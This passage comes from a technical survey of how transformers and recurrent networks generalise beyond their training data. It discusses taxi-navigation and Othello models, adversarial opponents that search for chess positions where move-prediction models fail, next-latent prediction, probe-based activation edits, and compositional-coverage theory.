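Now suppose the training strings come from fair coin flips, while 90% of the symbols in the test strings are ones. The recurrent network needs to handle only four situations, the two values of its bit combined with the two possible symbols. The test visits none of these more than about 1.8 times as often as training does. The transformer needs to handle totals. A total of 90 occurs in 13% of test strings but in only about one in 70 million billion training strings, a ratio of around 10¹⁶. (No source reports these figures.)

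Both networks have the same data and the same density ratio over prefixes. The transformer lacks coverage only because its method depends on the total. A defender of coverage theory can call this poor coverage by taking the ratio over the network's own summaries instead of over prefixes, but coverage then depends on the model as well as the data.

This difference in method seems to matter in an experiment from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. Each input is a rearrangement of five objects, and the network must report the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far, which is one of 60 possible states. Teoh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of 12 inputs, together with a small recurrent network that learned to predict the transformer's last-layer activations one step ahead. They then tested both on sequences of 36 inputs.

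The training sequences had at most 12 inputs, so the density ratio for longer sequences is infinite for both networks. The transformer failed on these longer sequences, but the recurrent network was more than 95% accurate at 36 inputs, despite having fewer than half as many parameters. Training a two-layer transformer directly on sequences of 36 inputs did not solve the problem, so missing data wasn't its main obstacle. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve this task at every length.

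Shortcuts explain less of the chess results, because the recurrent networks also got worse on random play, and the largest transformer did better there than the largest SLiCE. The evidence from the taxi models is mixed. Beckmann and colleagues found that erasing a network's earlier estimates of the taxi's position cut its accuracy at locating the taxi from nearly 100% to 11–17%, depending on the model. The taxi models therefore build on earlier estimates rather than working out each position from the full list of turns. But they can't do this one turn at a time over a whole ride, because they have 48 layers and rides can last 99 turns.

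### Predicting the next internal state

The small recurrent network in that experiment is a by-product of next-latent prediction, a training method that Teoh and colleagues designed to push transformers towards consistent updates. An ordinary transformer can look up any earlier token, so next-token training does not force it to gather everything relevant into its current activations. Next-latent prediction also trains a small helper network, alongside the transformer, to predict the transformer's next last-layer activations from its current ones and the next token. Training adjusts the transformer as well as the helper to reduce the helper's errors, which favours activations that a simple rule can update. After training, the transformer does not need the helper and runs exactly as an ordinary transformer does.

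The theory behind the method uses the idea of a belief state, a summary of the past that is as useful for predicting the future as the past itself. Let h_t be the last-layer activations after the tokens x₁ to x_t. They are a belief state if

P(all later tokens | h_t) = P(all later tokens | x₁, …, x_t)

Teoh and colleagues prove that h_t is a belief state if the transformer gives the correct probabilities for the next token and the helper correctly predicts the next activations from h_t and that token alone. The proof works backwards from the end of the sequence, but the idea is easier to follow forwards. From h_t, one can read the probabilities of the next token. For each possible token, the helper gives the next activations, from which one can read the probabilities of the token after that, and so on to the end. The activations h_t therefore contain everything needed to predict the rest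 of the sequence.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that two routes to the same intersection produce the same activations, because a complete copy of the prefix is also a belief state and is easy to update by appending the latest token. A limited number of activations may encourage the two routes to share a representation in practice, but that limit isn't part of the proof. The theorem's conditions also concern sequences from the training distribution, so a network could satisfy them perfectly and still fail after a prefix that never occurs there.

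For the taxi test, Teoh and colleagues trained networks with four objectives on the 91 million random walks, for six passes through the data. Multi-token prediction trains the network to predict several future tokens at once. The joint version predicts each of these tokens given the true tokens in between. The detours in this test replace the network's choice with a random legal turn at three quarters of the steps.

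| Objective | Valid rides | Compression | Valid rides with detours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Multi-token | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Joint multi-token | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% |
| Next-latent | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

All four networks predict a legal turn essentially 100% of the time on ordinary test rides. Next-latent prediction cut failures under detours from 15% to 5% with no change to the data, so the random walks already contained enough information for a more robust model. The belief-state theorem probably doesn't explain the gain, because multi-token prediction has no such guarantee and did equally well on detours. The paper's text claims that next-latent prediction beats every alternative on every measure, but its table shows a tie on detours.

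These tests are also less tightly controlled than the chess experiment, because a quarter of the turns come from the network being tested, so the prefixes differ slightly between networks. They would have to differ greatly to explain a threefold drop in failures, but nobody has measured how much they do.

### A new objective on shortest paths

A better objective helped much less on data that contain only shortest paths. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) first argued on theoretical grounds that multi-token prediction has a harmful side effect. Training with it makes the activations for prefixes that lead to the same future more similar, which helps the network recognise that two routes have reached the same place, but it can also make the steps available now harder to tell apart.

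This effect appeared in a tiny linear model trained on two paths, A→C→E and B→D→E. With next-token training, the model learned only the steps it was shown. With two-token training, it also strengthened the step from A to D, which never occurs in the data. Both C and D lead to E, so learning to reach E from C also made D look like a good next step from A. In larger tests on artificial street maps with 100 nodes, the probability that a transformer gave to legal moves fell from 99.8% with next-token training to 98.9% when it predicted four tokens ahead.

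Their remedy, latent semantic enhancement, adds two penalties to multi-token prediction. To predict a token several steps ahead, the network transforms its current activations into an estimate of later ones. One penalty pulls this estimate towards the activations the network produces after reading the intervening tokens. The other pulls it towards the network's stored vector for the target token. On the artificial street map, the remedy raised the probability to 99.4%, recovering about half of what had been lost.

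Zhong and colleagues then trained taxi models on the shortest-path rides. With detours at 1% of steps, the share of valid rides rose from 69.2% with next-token training to 71.6% with eight-token prediction and 73.3% with the remedy added. Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so the total gain is about two standard errors, and the 1.7-point gain from the remedy is within the noise. The new model was also worse at telling different states apart, with distinction precision falling from 0.36 to 0.29.

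Changing the objective thus removed about an eighth of the detour failures on shortest-path data, compared with two thirds on random walks. The tests differ too much for a precise comparison, since the shortest-path test used detours at 1% of steps and the random-walk test used them at 75%. Still, this difference would be expected if shortest paths lack information about other legal turns, because a new objective can help a network make better use of its training rides but can't add information about streets that those rides don't reveal. In Vafa and colleagues' tests, training on random walks instead raised the share of valid rides to 100% with detours at 1% of steps.

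### A narrower network and more passes

Beckmann and colleagues compared three 48-layer models trained on the same random walks. In their stress test, a model navigates between distant points without interference. Their detour test again forces the model to take its lowest-ranked legal turns. A slip is a step where the activations point more strongly to a wrong intersection than to the right one.

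| Width and objective | Tokens read in training | Stress rides with no illegal turn | Detour success | Slips per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,600, next token | 4.7 billion | 91.5% | 63.1% | 1.52% |
| 384, next token | 28.4 billion | 96.7% | 77.5% | 0.56% |
| 384, next-latent | 28.4 billion | 97.3% | 78.5% | 0.24% |

The narrower models do better on both tests, although their maps are not clearly better. When Beckmann and colleagues edited the encoded position, the wide model chose the appropriate turn in more than half of the trials at 94.0% of intersections, compared with 88.5% for the narrow next-token model. They attribute the driving gap to how reliably each model tracks its position.

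The comparison doesn't establish that narrowness helps, because the wide model made one training pass over the rides while the narrow models made six. Beckmann and colleagues acknowledge that longer training may explain part of the difference.

The two narrow models had the same budget and differed only in their objective. Next-latent prediction more than halved the rate of slips but improved detour success by only one percentage point, which is within sampling error if each model drove about 1,000 rides. Teoh and colleagues found a much larger gain, but they used random detours, so the advantage may not carry over to detours that target each model's least likely turns.

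Further measurements suggest that extra passes through the data help. Beckmann and colleagues trained another narrow next-token model and examined it at intervals. Editing the position usually worked at 77.9% of intersections after 110,000 updates and at 88.1% after 300,000. One pass through the rides takes about 72,000 updates, assuming full batches, so the model had already trained on every ride at least once by 110,000 updates. The later improvement came from repetition, which does not increase coverage. Some of the wide model's failures may therefore come from stopping after one pass, even where the data contained the rides it needed.

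## Searches for inputs that break the model

The tests so far either fix the inputs in advance or follow a simple rule, such as forcing the turn that a network ranks lowest. A program that searches for mistakes can find inputs that those tests would almost never reach. Balogh and Jelasity built such programs for chess. They call a model sound if it chooses a legal next move after every legal sequence of moves that doesn't end the game, so a single counterexample shows that a model is unsound, even if it would rarely occur in ordinary play.

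These searches test a model's soundness, meaning that every game it produces is legal. They don't test whether it can produce every legal game. A theorem that Gold published in 1967 implies that no learner can guarantee both properties from example sequences alone. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that a learner can, in principle, achieve soundness by itself.

### Opponents that play only legal moves

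All 24 models are transformers with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, and each was trained for three passes through one of six data sets. Three of the data sets contain 500,000, two million and ten million random games. The other three contain 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase collection, eight million games that the chess program Stockfish played against weaker and stronger programs, and 16 million human games from Lichess. Balogh and Jelasity removed every game longer than 150 moves, counting each player's turn as one move.

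On each data set, one model was trained to predict the next token. Another was trained to give equal probability to every legal option, first across the squares with a movable piece and then across the squares that the chosen piece could reach. Two more models combined these objectives with the board probe described earlier.

The legal-options objective changes the target but keeps the prefixes, so it comes close to an experiment that the Othello comparison lacked. On held-out Lichess games, it cut the legal-move error from 0.15% to 0.02%. The human games therefore covered those prefixes well enough to train a better model, but the recorded moves were less informative about the rules than the legal options were. With only 500,000 Millionbase games, the error fell slightly, from 3.60% to 3.29%.

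In the attacks, each game starts with ten moves from a training game. An opponent then plays White, and the model plays Black, always using its top prediction. The model fails if it predicts an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game is over. The table shows the results over 1,000 openings for the next-token model trained on ten million random games.

| Legal move the opponent picks | Games failed | Failed by an illegal move | Average moves after the opening | Illegal moves per 100 model moves |
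| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The one after which some illegal reply is most probable | 97.2% | 44.5% | 51.5 | 1.7 |
| The one that most disrupts the board probe | 54.1% | 13.4% | 43.9 | 0.61 |
| The one the model finds least likely | 51.6% | 25.6% | 96.7 | 0.53 |
| The one the model finds most likely | 17.2% | 6.0% | 46.7 | 0.26 |
| A random one | 67.3% | 9.3% | 106.5 | 0.17 |

(The last column isn't in the paper. It divides the share of games that failed by an illegal move by the number of moves the model made, taken as half the average length.)

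The first opponent is the only one that looks ahead for illegal replies, and it was the most successful against every model. The density ratio over prefixes can't explain its advantage. Every legal move is equally likely in the random training games, so an opponent that chooses deterministically multiplies the density ratio by the number of legal moves, whichever move it picks. The top four opponents in the table all choose this way, yet they induce illegal moves at rates that differ by a factor of more than six. They may lead the game into different kinds of position, so ratios over states might explain some of the difference, but nobody has measured those ratios.

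The original detour test steers the game towards the least likely move. Balogh and Jelasity found that this worked about as well as random play, which seems to count against coverage, since less familiar moves should do more harm. If only illegal moves count, however, the least likely moves did more harm than random ones. Against the model in the table, they led to an illegal move in 25.6% of games, compared with 9.3% for random moves. For the model trained on two million random games, the figures were 61.1% and 29.8%.

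This doesn't support the coverage explanation either. When a model trained on random games assigns a legal move a low probability, the low probability reflects the model's error, not a shortage of examples. The model may already no longer correctly represent the piece that is about to move.

The Lichess model gives a fairer test, because its probabilities do roughly follow how often people play each move. From familiar openings, it failed in about 7% of games when the opponent played the moves it gave the lowest probability, and in 10.7% when the opponent played random moves. Perhaps random moves are already so rare in human play that choosing even rarer ones makes little difference.

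### Unfamiliar openings

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the Lichess model looked sound mainly because it concentrates its probability on a few strong moves, which keep bringing the game back to positions like those in its training data. To test this, they replaced the ten training moves with 20, 40 or 60 random legal moves. The table shows the share of games in which the next-token model failed.

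| Opponent | 10 training moves | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest | about 39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| Random moves | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| Least likely moves | about 7% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 37.4% |
| Most likely moves | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |

(The two approximate figures come from subtracting the increases that the paper reports.)

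These results are the strongest support for the coverage explanation in the attack experiments. The model and each opponent's method stay the same, and against three of the four opponents the failure rate rises steadily as the openings become less like human play. The exception is the opponent that plays the moves the model ranks highest. In most of the failures against this opponent from familiar openings, the model wrongly predicts that the game is over. People often resign long before checkmate, and a random opening may make the position look less like one in which someone would resign.

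Longer openings also bring the game closer to move 150, where the training data end. A game that starts after 60 random moves has 90 left before that point, compared with 140 after a ten-move opening. Using openings of 20, 40 and 60 moves taken from the training data would separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of length. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) released the models in *chess-models*, so anyone could run this control. But length can't explain much of the first step, from the familiar ten-move opening to 20 random moves. That step adds only ten moves, and it accounts for more than half of the strongest opponent's total gain.

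Random openings may also produce positions that are harder for any player. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) measured a similar effect in general-purpose language models. The side to move was in check in 54.0% of positions with randomly placed pieces and in 0.4% of ordinary ones. A player in check has few legal replies. On the random positions, the models' illegal-move rates ranged from 21.9% to 99.3% when the side to move was in check and from 0.9% to 87.8% when it was not.

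Difficulty did not fully explain the rise in illegal moves there, because they remained more common in unfamiliar positions when the side to move was not in check. Random opening moves presumably produce far fewer checks than random placement does. Still, difficulty may also contribute to the chess models' errors, since the most common ones include trying to move a piece that is blocked or cannot answer a check. Comparing positions with the same number of legal replies, in and out of check, would show how much of the rise comes from difficulty.

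### Human games against random games

The model trained on ten million random games fails in 67.3% of games against random moves, even when they start from openings in its training data. The Lichess model fails less often, in 49.5% of games, after 60 random moves. This looks like the opposite of the Othello result, in which random training games produced the more robust model.

The amount of data can't explain much of the gap. The Lichess set has 62% more games, but they are shorter, so it contains only 17% more moves.

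The number of moves left to play matters more. After a familiar opening, the Lichess model's games against a random opponent last another 50 moves on average, while those of the model trained on random games last another 107. This is probably because a model trained on human games plays well enough to checkmate a random opponent quickly. Each model plays half of these moves, so the Lichess model has about 25 chances to make a mistake in each game and the other model has about 53.

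Only 4.9% of the Lichess model's games end in an illegal move, which is about 0.19 illegal moves per 100 of its own moves, compared with 0.17 for the model trained on random games. By this measure, the two are about equally reliable against random moves, and the large gap in failed games comes from longer games and other kinds of failure. The paper doesn't give game lengths or a breakdown of failures for the random openings, so the same correction isn't possible there.

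The Lichess model also benefits from its narrow choice of moves. It only has to identify one strong legal move, while a model trained on random games has to pick its top prediction from many moves with nearly equal probability. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the attacks with models that sampled each token from their four most likely options. The Lichess model's failure rate against random moves rose from 10.7% to 24.6%, while the rate for the model trained on random games rose only from 67.3% to 70.3%. Some of the Lichess model's apparent soundness therefore depends on always using its top prediction.

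The two training sets are closer in size at 500,000 games. Against a random opponent, the model trained on random games makes about 1.5 illegal moves per 100, and the Millionbase model makes about 2.2. The coverage explanation predicts this advantage for random data, but the difference is modest, and the random set contains 29% more moves.

### Do the errors shrink as data are added?

If the failures are estimation error, they should shrink as the training set grows. The three random data sets differ only in size, so they are a natural place to check. The table converts the attack results into rates per 100 of the model's own moves, using the average game lengths in the paper. Against a random opponent, those are 79, 93 and 107 moves after the opening. (These conversions are rough and don't appear in the paper. They treat every move as an equal chance to fail.)

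| Random training games | Illegal on held-out games | Games failed, random opponent | All failures per 100 moves, random opponent | Illegal per 100 moves, random opponent | Illegal per 100 moves, strongest opponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500,000 | 3.66% | 95.4% | 2.4 | 1.5 | 8.1 |
| 2 million | 0.86% | 85.4% | 1.8 | 0.64 | 5.0 |
| 10 million | 0.14% | 67.3% | 1.3 | 0.17 | 1.7 |

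On held-out games, twenty times as much data cut the error by a factor of 26, slightly faster than the standard 1/n rate under realizability. The illegal-move rate fell by a factor of about nine against a random opponent and about five against the strongest opponent.

The total failure rate against a random opponent fell by less than half. It fell so slowly mostly because of failures that the paper's breakdown counts neither as illegal moves nor as wrongly predicted endings. These rose from 9% of games for the smallest data set to 20% for the middle one and 42% for the largest. Balogh and Jelasity don't explain them, but they probably happen after move 150. A better model reaches that point more often, and training on more games of at most 150 moves doesn't teach it how to continue.

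Up to move 150, the errors behave broadly like estimation error, though they shrink more slowly under attack. The strongest opponent raises the illegal-move rate to about twice the held-out rate for the smallest data set and about twelve times for the largest. Even a fixed density ratio wouldn't imply any particular multiple, and the ratio here isn't fixed, because the opponent adapts its moves to each model's remaining errors.

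These comparisons don't show that the extra data alone caused the improvement. Every model made three passes through its data set, so the model with twenty times as many games also received twenty times as many weight updates. Training a model on the smallest set for 60 passes would show how much of the gain comes from the extra updates, although that many repetitions could cause overfitting.

### Past move 150

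Balogh and Jelasity removed all games longer than 150 moves, so any prefix beyond that length has probability zero in training and an infinite density ratio. This is a clear case of no coverage. Many models, especially those trained on large data sets with the legal-options objective, become extremely unreliable soon after move 150.

The collapse distorts comparisons of training objectives. Against random moves, the Lichess model trained on legal options fails in 91.4% of games, compared with 10.7% for the next-token version. Yet the legal-options model lasts an average of 132 moves after the opening, and only 15.1% of its games end in an illegal move, according to the breakdown. Its training doesn't favor winning moves, so its games tend to continue past the training lengths. The next-token model usually wins or draws before then.

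A board at move 150 would allow nearly the same legal moves if it had arisen 50 moves earlier, and some of these boards must resemble ones in the training games. But the training data certainly lack sequences this long. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the models don't use abstract board representations that are independent of length. Alternatively, a network could have a useful board representation but be unable to compute it correctly when the input is too long.

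Their second set of models makes the latter possibility more plausible. They trained another 24 networks with the LLaMA architecture on the same data. These were generally easier to break before move 150, but some could still predict legal moves after it, especially those trained on legal options. The original networks follow the GPT-2 design, which learns a separate vector for each token position. No training game used the vectors for positions beyond the length limit. LLaMA instead encodes how far apart two tokens are, and many of the distances in a longer game also occur in training games. Balogh and Jelasity suspect this explains the difference.

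An infinite density ratio doesn't make failure certain, just as a straight line can still be accurate beyond the data it was fitted to. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) considers cases where the old and new inputs are related in some deeper way. A chess model's ability to use such a relation seems to depend partly on how it encodes position.

### Average errors and chosen errors

Soundness is a worst-case property because it requires a legal answer after every prefix, whereas a coverage bound starts from an average. If a model's average error on the training distribution is ε, only prefixes with probability above ε are guaranteed to be error-free, since a wrong answer on any one of them would alone raise the average above ε.

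For the model trained on ten million random games, ε is about 0.14%. These games last 97 moves on average, so the starting position makes up about 1% of all prefixes. White has 20 possible first moves, so each one-move prefix makes up only about 0.05%. The measured error thus guarantees a legal prediction in the starting position and nowhere else. (No source makes this calculation, and it ignores sampling error in the estimate of ε.)

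An opponent that can reach any prefix could choose all its test games from the 0.14% of inputs where the model fails. The density ratio would then be at least 1/0.0014, or about 700, and the basic bound would allow an error of 100%. The bound is exact in this case, but it guarantees nothing about the model's accuracy. Real opponents have less freedom because they control only White's moves and the model replies, but they don't need much freedom to make the model fail.

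Suppose White has 25 legal moves at each turn, and each has an independent 0.14% chance of leading to an illegal reply. The strongest opponent gets about 26 turns per game, so it can examine about 650 moves and would find at least one that works in about 60% of games. In the actual games, it drew an illegal move in 44.5%, and in another 50.2% the model failed by wrongly predicting the end of the game. By this rough estimate, a search can succeed in a large share of games even if errors are rare and spread across ordinary positions, so its success alone is not evidence of a large gap in the training data.

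Balogh and Jelasity argue instead that the search finds whole regions where the model's knowledge is poor, not just isolated errors. The attack was designed for a model that always plays its top prediction, but the strongest opponent still succeeded in 95.8% of games when the model sampled from its four most likely tokens. Their reading would fit a coverage explanation better, but sampling also gives the model more ways to fail by itself. Against an opponent that played the model's own top-ranked moves, sampling raised the failure rate from 17.2% to 31.5%.

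Ordinary testing finds such errors slowly, and *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) warned that it can create a false sense of safety when failures are rare but catastrophic. A failed attack doesn't prove that there are no errors, either. When Balogh and Jelasity changed the strongest opponent to maximise the total probability of all illegal replies, instead of the probability of the single most likely one, its success rate against the Lichess model rose from about 39% to 48.1%.

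*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) describes a training method that minimises the loss on the worst distribution within a set distance of the training data. The method improves performance on hard inputs but somewhat worsens average performance. Its guarantee covers only distributions within that distance. Putting all the weight on 0.14% of the training distribution gives a chi-square divergence of at least about 700, and a method that allowed for shifts that large would have to guard against almost any shift.

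Most shifts are much milder than an attack. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) notes that real shifts are often not in the worst-case direction, so preparing for the worst case can do more harm than good. For example, the model trained on ten million random games makes illegal moves at a rate of 0.17% against the random opponent, close to its 0.14% on held-out games, compared with 1.7% against the strongest opponent.

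## Correct behaviour in states absent from the training data

The adversarial searches found errors close to the training data. Networks can also predict legal moves for prefixes, and even boards, that their training data do not contain. These successes count against the coverage explanation as much as failures on common inputs would.

### A missing opening

Black has four possible first moves in Othello: C5, D6, E3 and F4. Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on 20 million randomly generated games that never start with C5, which removes a quarter of the game tree. Its legal-move error was 0.02%, compared with 0.01% when the training data included all four openings.

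The paper leaves some doubt about what the 0.02% measures. It says the network had seen none of the test sequences, but it describes a change only to the training set. If the test games kept all four openings, only a quarter of them began with C5. The error on those games would then be about 0.05%, assuming it stayed at 0.01% on the rest. Both error rates are very low for prefixes with an infinite density ratio.

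The missing games took away prefixes, but not necessarily boards. Li and colleagues note that the training games may still reach some of the test boards by other move orders. For example, the moves C5, C6, D6 and the moves D6, C6, C5 produce the same position. If every legal move is equally likely, one in 36 training games starts with the second sequence, which makes about 550,000 games. One in 12 games that open with C5 starts with the first sequence, so the state ratio for this board is only 3. (This example is not in the paper. Boards one or two moves into a C5 game are always new, because no other move order leads to them.)

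The training games also contain the local patterns that make a move legal, because whatever the opening, lines of discs that a move can trap occur all over the board. The experiment therefore rules out memorised move sequences as the explanation, as Li and colleagues intended, but coverage of states or of local patterns could still explain the result.

### Boards that no game can reach

Interventions can also take a model outside its state coverage, because an edit can install a board that no legal game produces. For example, no legal game leaves a disc isolated from all the others, since every new disc must touch an opposing one. Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits that installed unreachable boards and 1,000 that installed reachable ones. They adjusted the activations at the latest token position until the probe's output matched the desired board, and repeated this in each of the last five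 layers. The edits cut the average number of errors on unreachable boards from 2.59 to 0.06, about half the average after edits to reachable boards.

Nanda and colleagues also erased discs by adding the vector for an empty square at every layer. The mean error fell from 2.73 to 0.02. In Othello, a square stays occupied once someone plays there, so the training data never includes a position in which a square that has been played is empty.

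A later study, *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026), separated reachable from unreachable boards more strictly, using an exhaustive search to decide whether any game could end on each edited board. In ordinary Othello, every editing method worked about equally well on both kinds.

State coverage cannot explain these results. Editing the encoded board changes the correct answer but not the prefix, so a bound over prefixes doesn't apply. We can instead treat the later layers as a separate predictor that takes the encoded board as input. Each encoded board then has a fixed set of legal moves, as covariate shift requires. But an unreachable board has probability zero in training, so its density ratio is infinite and the basic bound would allow an error every time. The later layers must have generalized from reachable boards.

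Baldwin replaced the whole board at once. He used the inverse of a linear probe to convert a board from a different game into a complete set of activations, then overwrote the network's own activations after one layer. Over roughly 28,000 such replacements, the network gave the least probability to illegal moves when he made the change after layer 4 or 5, even though the board was most readable at layer 6. When he replaced the board at earlier layers, the network mostly went back to the true board. Replacements at later layers wiped out information that the network needed to work out the legal moves.

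Baldwin inserted boards from real games, so his experiment doesn't test unreachable states. The mismatch between board and prefix was new, because a prefix determines its board exactly and the training data could never have paired one game's moves with another game's board. In the example he shows, the network still separated legal from illegal moves clearly, though not perfectly.

### What an edit leaves untested

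The edits are less precise than the low error rates suggest. In one of Baldwin's examples, he changed the disc on A1 from white to black, which should not have affected the legal moves. The edit also turned B2 black in the network's representation, and the network then gave a low probability to B4, which was legal on the intended board but not on the one the edit had produced. Baldwin could not tell whether the network mixes A1 and B2 or his probe had picked up a correlation between them.

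Li and colleagues also found that when they changed the network's representation of the disc on C4 at one layer, the next layer changed it back, though repeated edits eventually persisted. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) attributes the weaker effect of single-layer edits to the earlier token positions, which still carry information about the true board into later layers.

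A failed edit, however, can result from the editing method rather than from the network's inability to handle the board. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* includes variants of Othello in which discs never change colour, so changing the colour of any one disc produces an unreachable board. In one variant, an editing method failed on such boards when fitted to all stages of the game but succeeded when fitted only to the stage at which the edit was made. The boards were unreachable in both cases, so the method was responsible for the first failure.

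Most importantly for the detour failures, an edit gives the network the board directly, so it tests whether the later layers can find the legal moves on an unfamiliar board, but not whether the network can work out the board from an unfamiliar prefix. The latter can't be tested for an unreachable board, because no prefix leads to it.

Another of Baldwin's edits comes closer to testing it. He changed the network's record of whose turn it was in an early layer, which forced the middle layers to work out the board again with the colours reversed. The new board was mostly coherent but contained mistakes, and in a typical example the network gave two illegal moves as much probability as the legal ones. Working out the board seems to be more easily disrupted than using it, at least by this kind of edit.

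### One board under several sets of rules

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, tested how closely a board representation depends on the rules of the game. One variant, NoMidFlip, flips only the two outermost trapped discs. Another, DelFlank, removes trapped discs and lets a player move to any square next to one of their own discs. They trained networks on 20 million games of ordinary Othello mixed with 20 million games of a variant, then fitted a separate linear probe for each set of rules.

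Vectors from the Othello probe edited the board in a variant nearly as well as vectors from the variant's own probe, even for DelFlank, where the two sets of vectors had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67 (identical directions would score 1). A third variant kept the rules but scrambled the names of the squares. After the researchers rotated one game's probe vectors to align with the other's, separately at each layer, the two sets had a similarity of 0.98. The researchers also applied one fixed rotation to the network's activations at a single layer while it read ordinary Othello games. With the rotation at any layer except the last, the network predicted the scrambled game's moves almost perfectly.

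These edits are evidence that a network can reuse the same representation of squares and discs under different rules, instead of learning a separate one for each game. They don't count as successes outside the training data, because the networks had trained on both games in each pair.

MetaOthello also contains a case where missing data seem to matter. Some move sequences are legal in both Othello and DelFlank but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues estimate that, of 20 million random DelFlank games, about 19,500 are still legal Othello after five moves, about 19 after ten, and at most one or so beyond twelve. The DelFlank probe was accurate on ordinary DelFlank games, but on shared sequences at layer 5 it was right for only about 67% of squares, while the Othello probe was right for about 99%.

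Coverage theory predicts this, but the network is not making a mistake, because a long sequence that is legal in both games almost certainly came from Othello, and training rewards the network for treating it that way. When the researchers pushed the layer 2 activations towards DelFlank, the probe's accuracy rose to 77.4%, and the predicted moves shifted towards DelFlank's rules. The network could therefore compute part of the missing board but normally didn't.

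### Covering parts instead of whole states

A defender of coverage theory can respond that the training data need to cover only the parts of a state, such as squares, lines and rules. An unreachable board may be new as a whole but still consist of familiar lines.

A count for Othello makes this plausible. From any square, look in one direction to the edge of the board, and note whether each square on the way is empty or holds one's own disc or an opponent's. There are about 131,000 such patterns for all squares and directions, compared with about 7 × 10²⁹ ways to fill the board. Twenty million random games contain roughly 1.2 billion positions, and each position shows 420 of the patterns. The average pattern therefore occurs nearly four million times, although the counts must be very uneven. (No source makes this count.)

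Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, prove conditions under which a model that has seen all the parts in training generalises to new combinations of them. In their main example, a network receives the position, shape, size and colour of two figures and must draw a picture of both. The training data have compositional support if they include every setting of each figure that appears in the test. The test pairs can all be new, so the density ratio can be infinite.

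To guarantee success, the theorem requires three conditions besides compositional support. The correct rule for combining the parts must be built into the network, which here means drawing each figure separately and laying one over the other. The training pictures must show enough of each part, so a background figure cannot always be hidden behind the other one. Finally, the network must fit the training distribution perfectly, and the theorem gives no limit on the error of a network that fits it only approximately.

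Wiedemer and colleagues trained two kinds of network, one with the built-in rule and an ordinary one of similar size, on 100,000 pictures in which one figure was limited to one or two settings while the other varied. They scored the networks by R², which is 1 for perfect drawings and 0 for always drawing the average picture. On new pictures of the training kind, the network with the rule scored 0.957 and the ordinary network scored 0.948. On all possible pairs of settings, the network with the rule scored 0.951 and the ordinary network scored −0.500. When the researchers left a range of positions for one figure out of the training pictures, the drawings by the network with the rule failed exactly in that range.

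The two networks had the same coverage of the parts, but only one generalised to new pairs. Othello-GPT, like the ordinary network, has no built-in rule for combining lines or squares, so the theorem does not explain its success. A transformer would first have to learn such a rule, and the theorem doesn't predict when it will.

### Parts defined by the data

In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) use the training data to define the parts. (An earlier version shared the title *The Coverage Principle* with an unrelated paper by Chen and colleagues.) Two fragments count as equivalent if, in the data, they give the same output in at least k shared contexts and never give different outputs in a shared context. An input is covered if swapping equivalent fragments can turn it into a training input. A program can work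 out which inputs are covered before training begins.

Their simplest task has three input tokens, each with 50 possible values. A random table converts the first two tokens into a hidden intermediate value, and a second table converts that value and the third token into the answer. Because the tables are random, there is no general rule for a network to discover, so swapping fragments is the main way to answer correctly on new inputs.

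With 5,000 training examples, every test input made from familiar table entries was covered at k = 1, which requires only one shared context, but one was too little evidence in practice. In an experiment with 10,000 examples, networks learned an input faster and answered it more accurately when it had more shared contexts. On uncovered inputs, accuracy stayed at the chance level of 2%, however long training lasted. The data needed for near-perfect accuracy grew as the number of token values raised to the power 2.26. That exponent stayed about the same for networks of 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so coverage had predictive value in this task.

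The forecast changed when the second token affected the answer both through the intermediate value and directly through the second table. Two fragments with the same intermediate value were then interchangeable only if they shared that second token. Networks had difficulty even when trained on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations. After 36,000 passes, one reached 96% accuracy without forming a single representation of the hidden state. Its activations still grouped inputs by the intermediate value and the second token together, rather than by the intermediate value alone.

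*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) tests a network on new sequences of familiar functions. The network reads a list of functions, such as sorting letters or keeping only the vowels, and must apply them to a six-letter string in the order listed. Module coverage describes how well the training data match the test in where each function appears and which functions are next to each other. Accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch in positions grew.

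The researchers also found that a new sequence of operations can compute the same function as one in the training data, which they call composition equivalence. For example, sorting a string and then taking its most frequent letter gives the same result as taking that letter and then sorting, so a network can answer one sequence by treating it like the other. Networks trained only on final outputs had mostly learned whole functions rather than parts they could recombine. They scored 70% when every test sequence shared its overall function with a training sequence, and 4% when none did.

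Networks trained to output each intermediate result did much better than those trained only on final answers, with near-perfect scores on random splits of sequences of a given length. Othello-GPT's training falls between the two. The model never receives the board, but it is trained to predict a move after every step, and the legal moves give partial information about the board each time. This may help it learn reusable steps that a network trained only on final answers would not.

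### Naming the parts before the test

Coverage of parts can predict a network's behaviour only if the researcher names the parts before seeing where the network fails. Wiedemer and colleagues point out that a function can have many decompositions. One treats the whole function as a single part, so covering the parts means covering every input. Their theorem needs only one decomposition that meets its conditions. This causes no problem in a proof, but it lets a researcher who is explaining a failure afterwards choose a decomposition to fit it.

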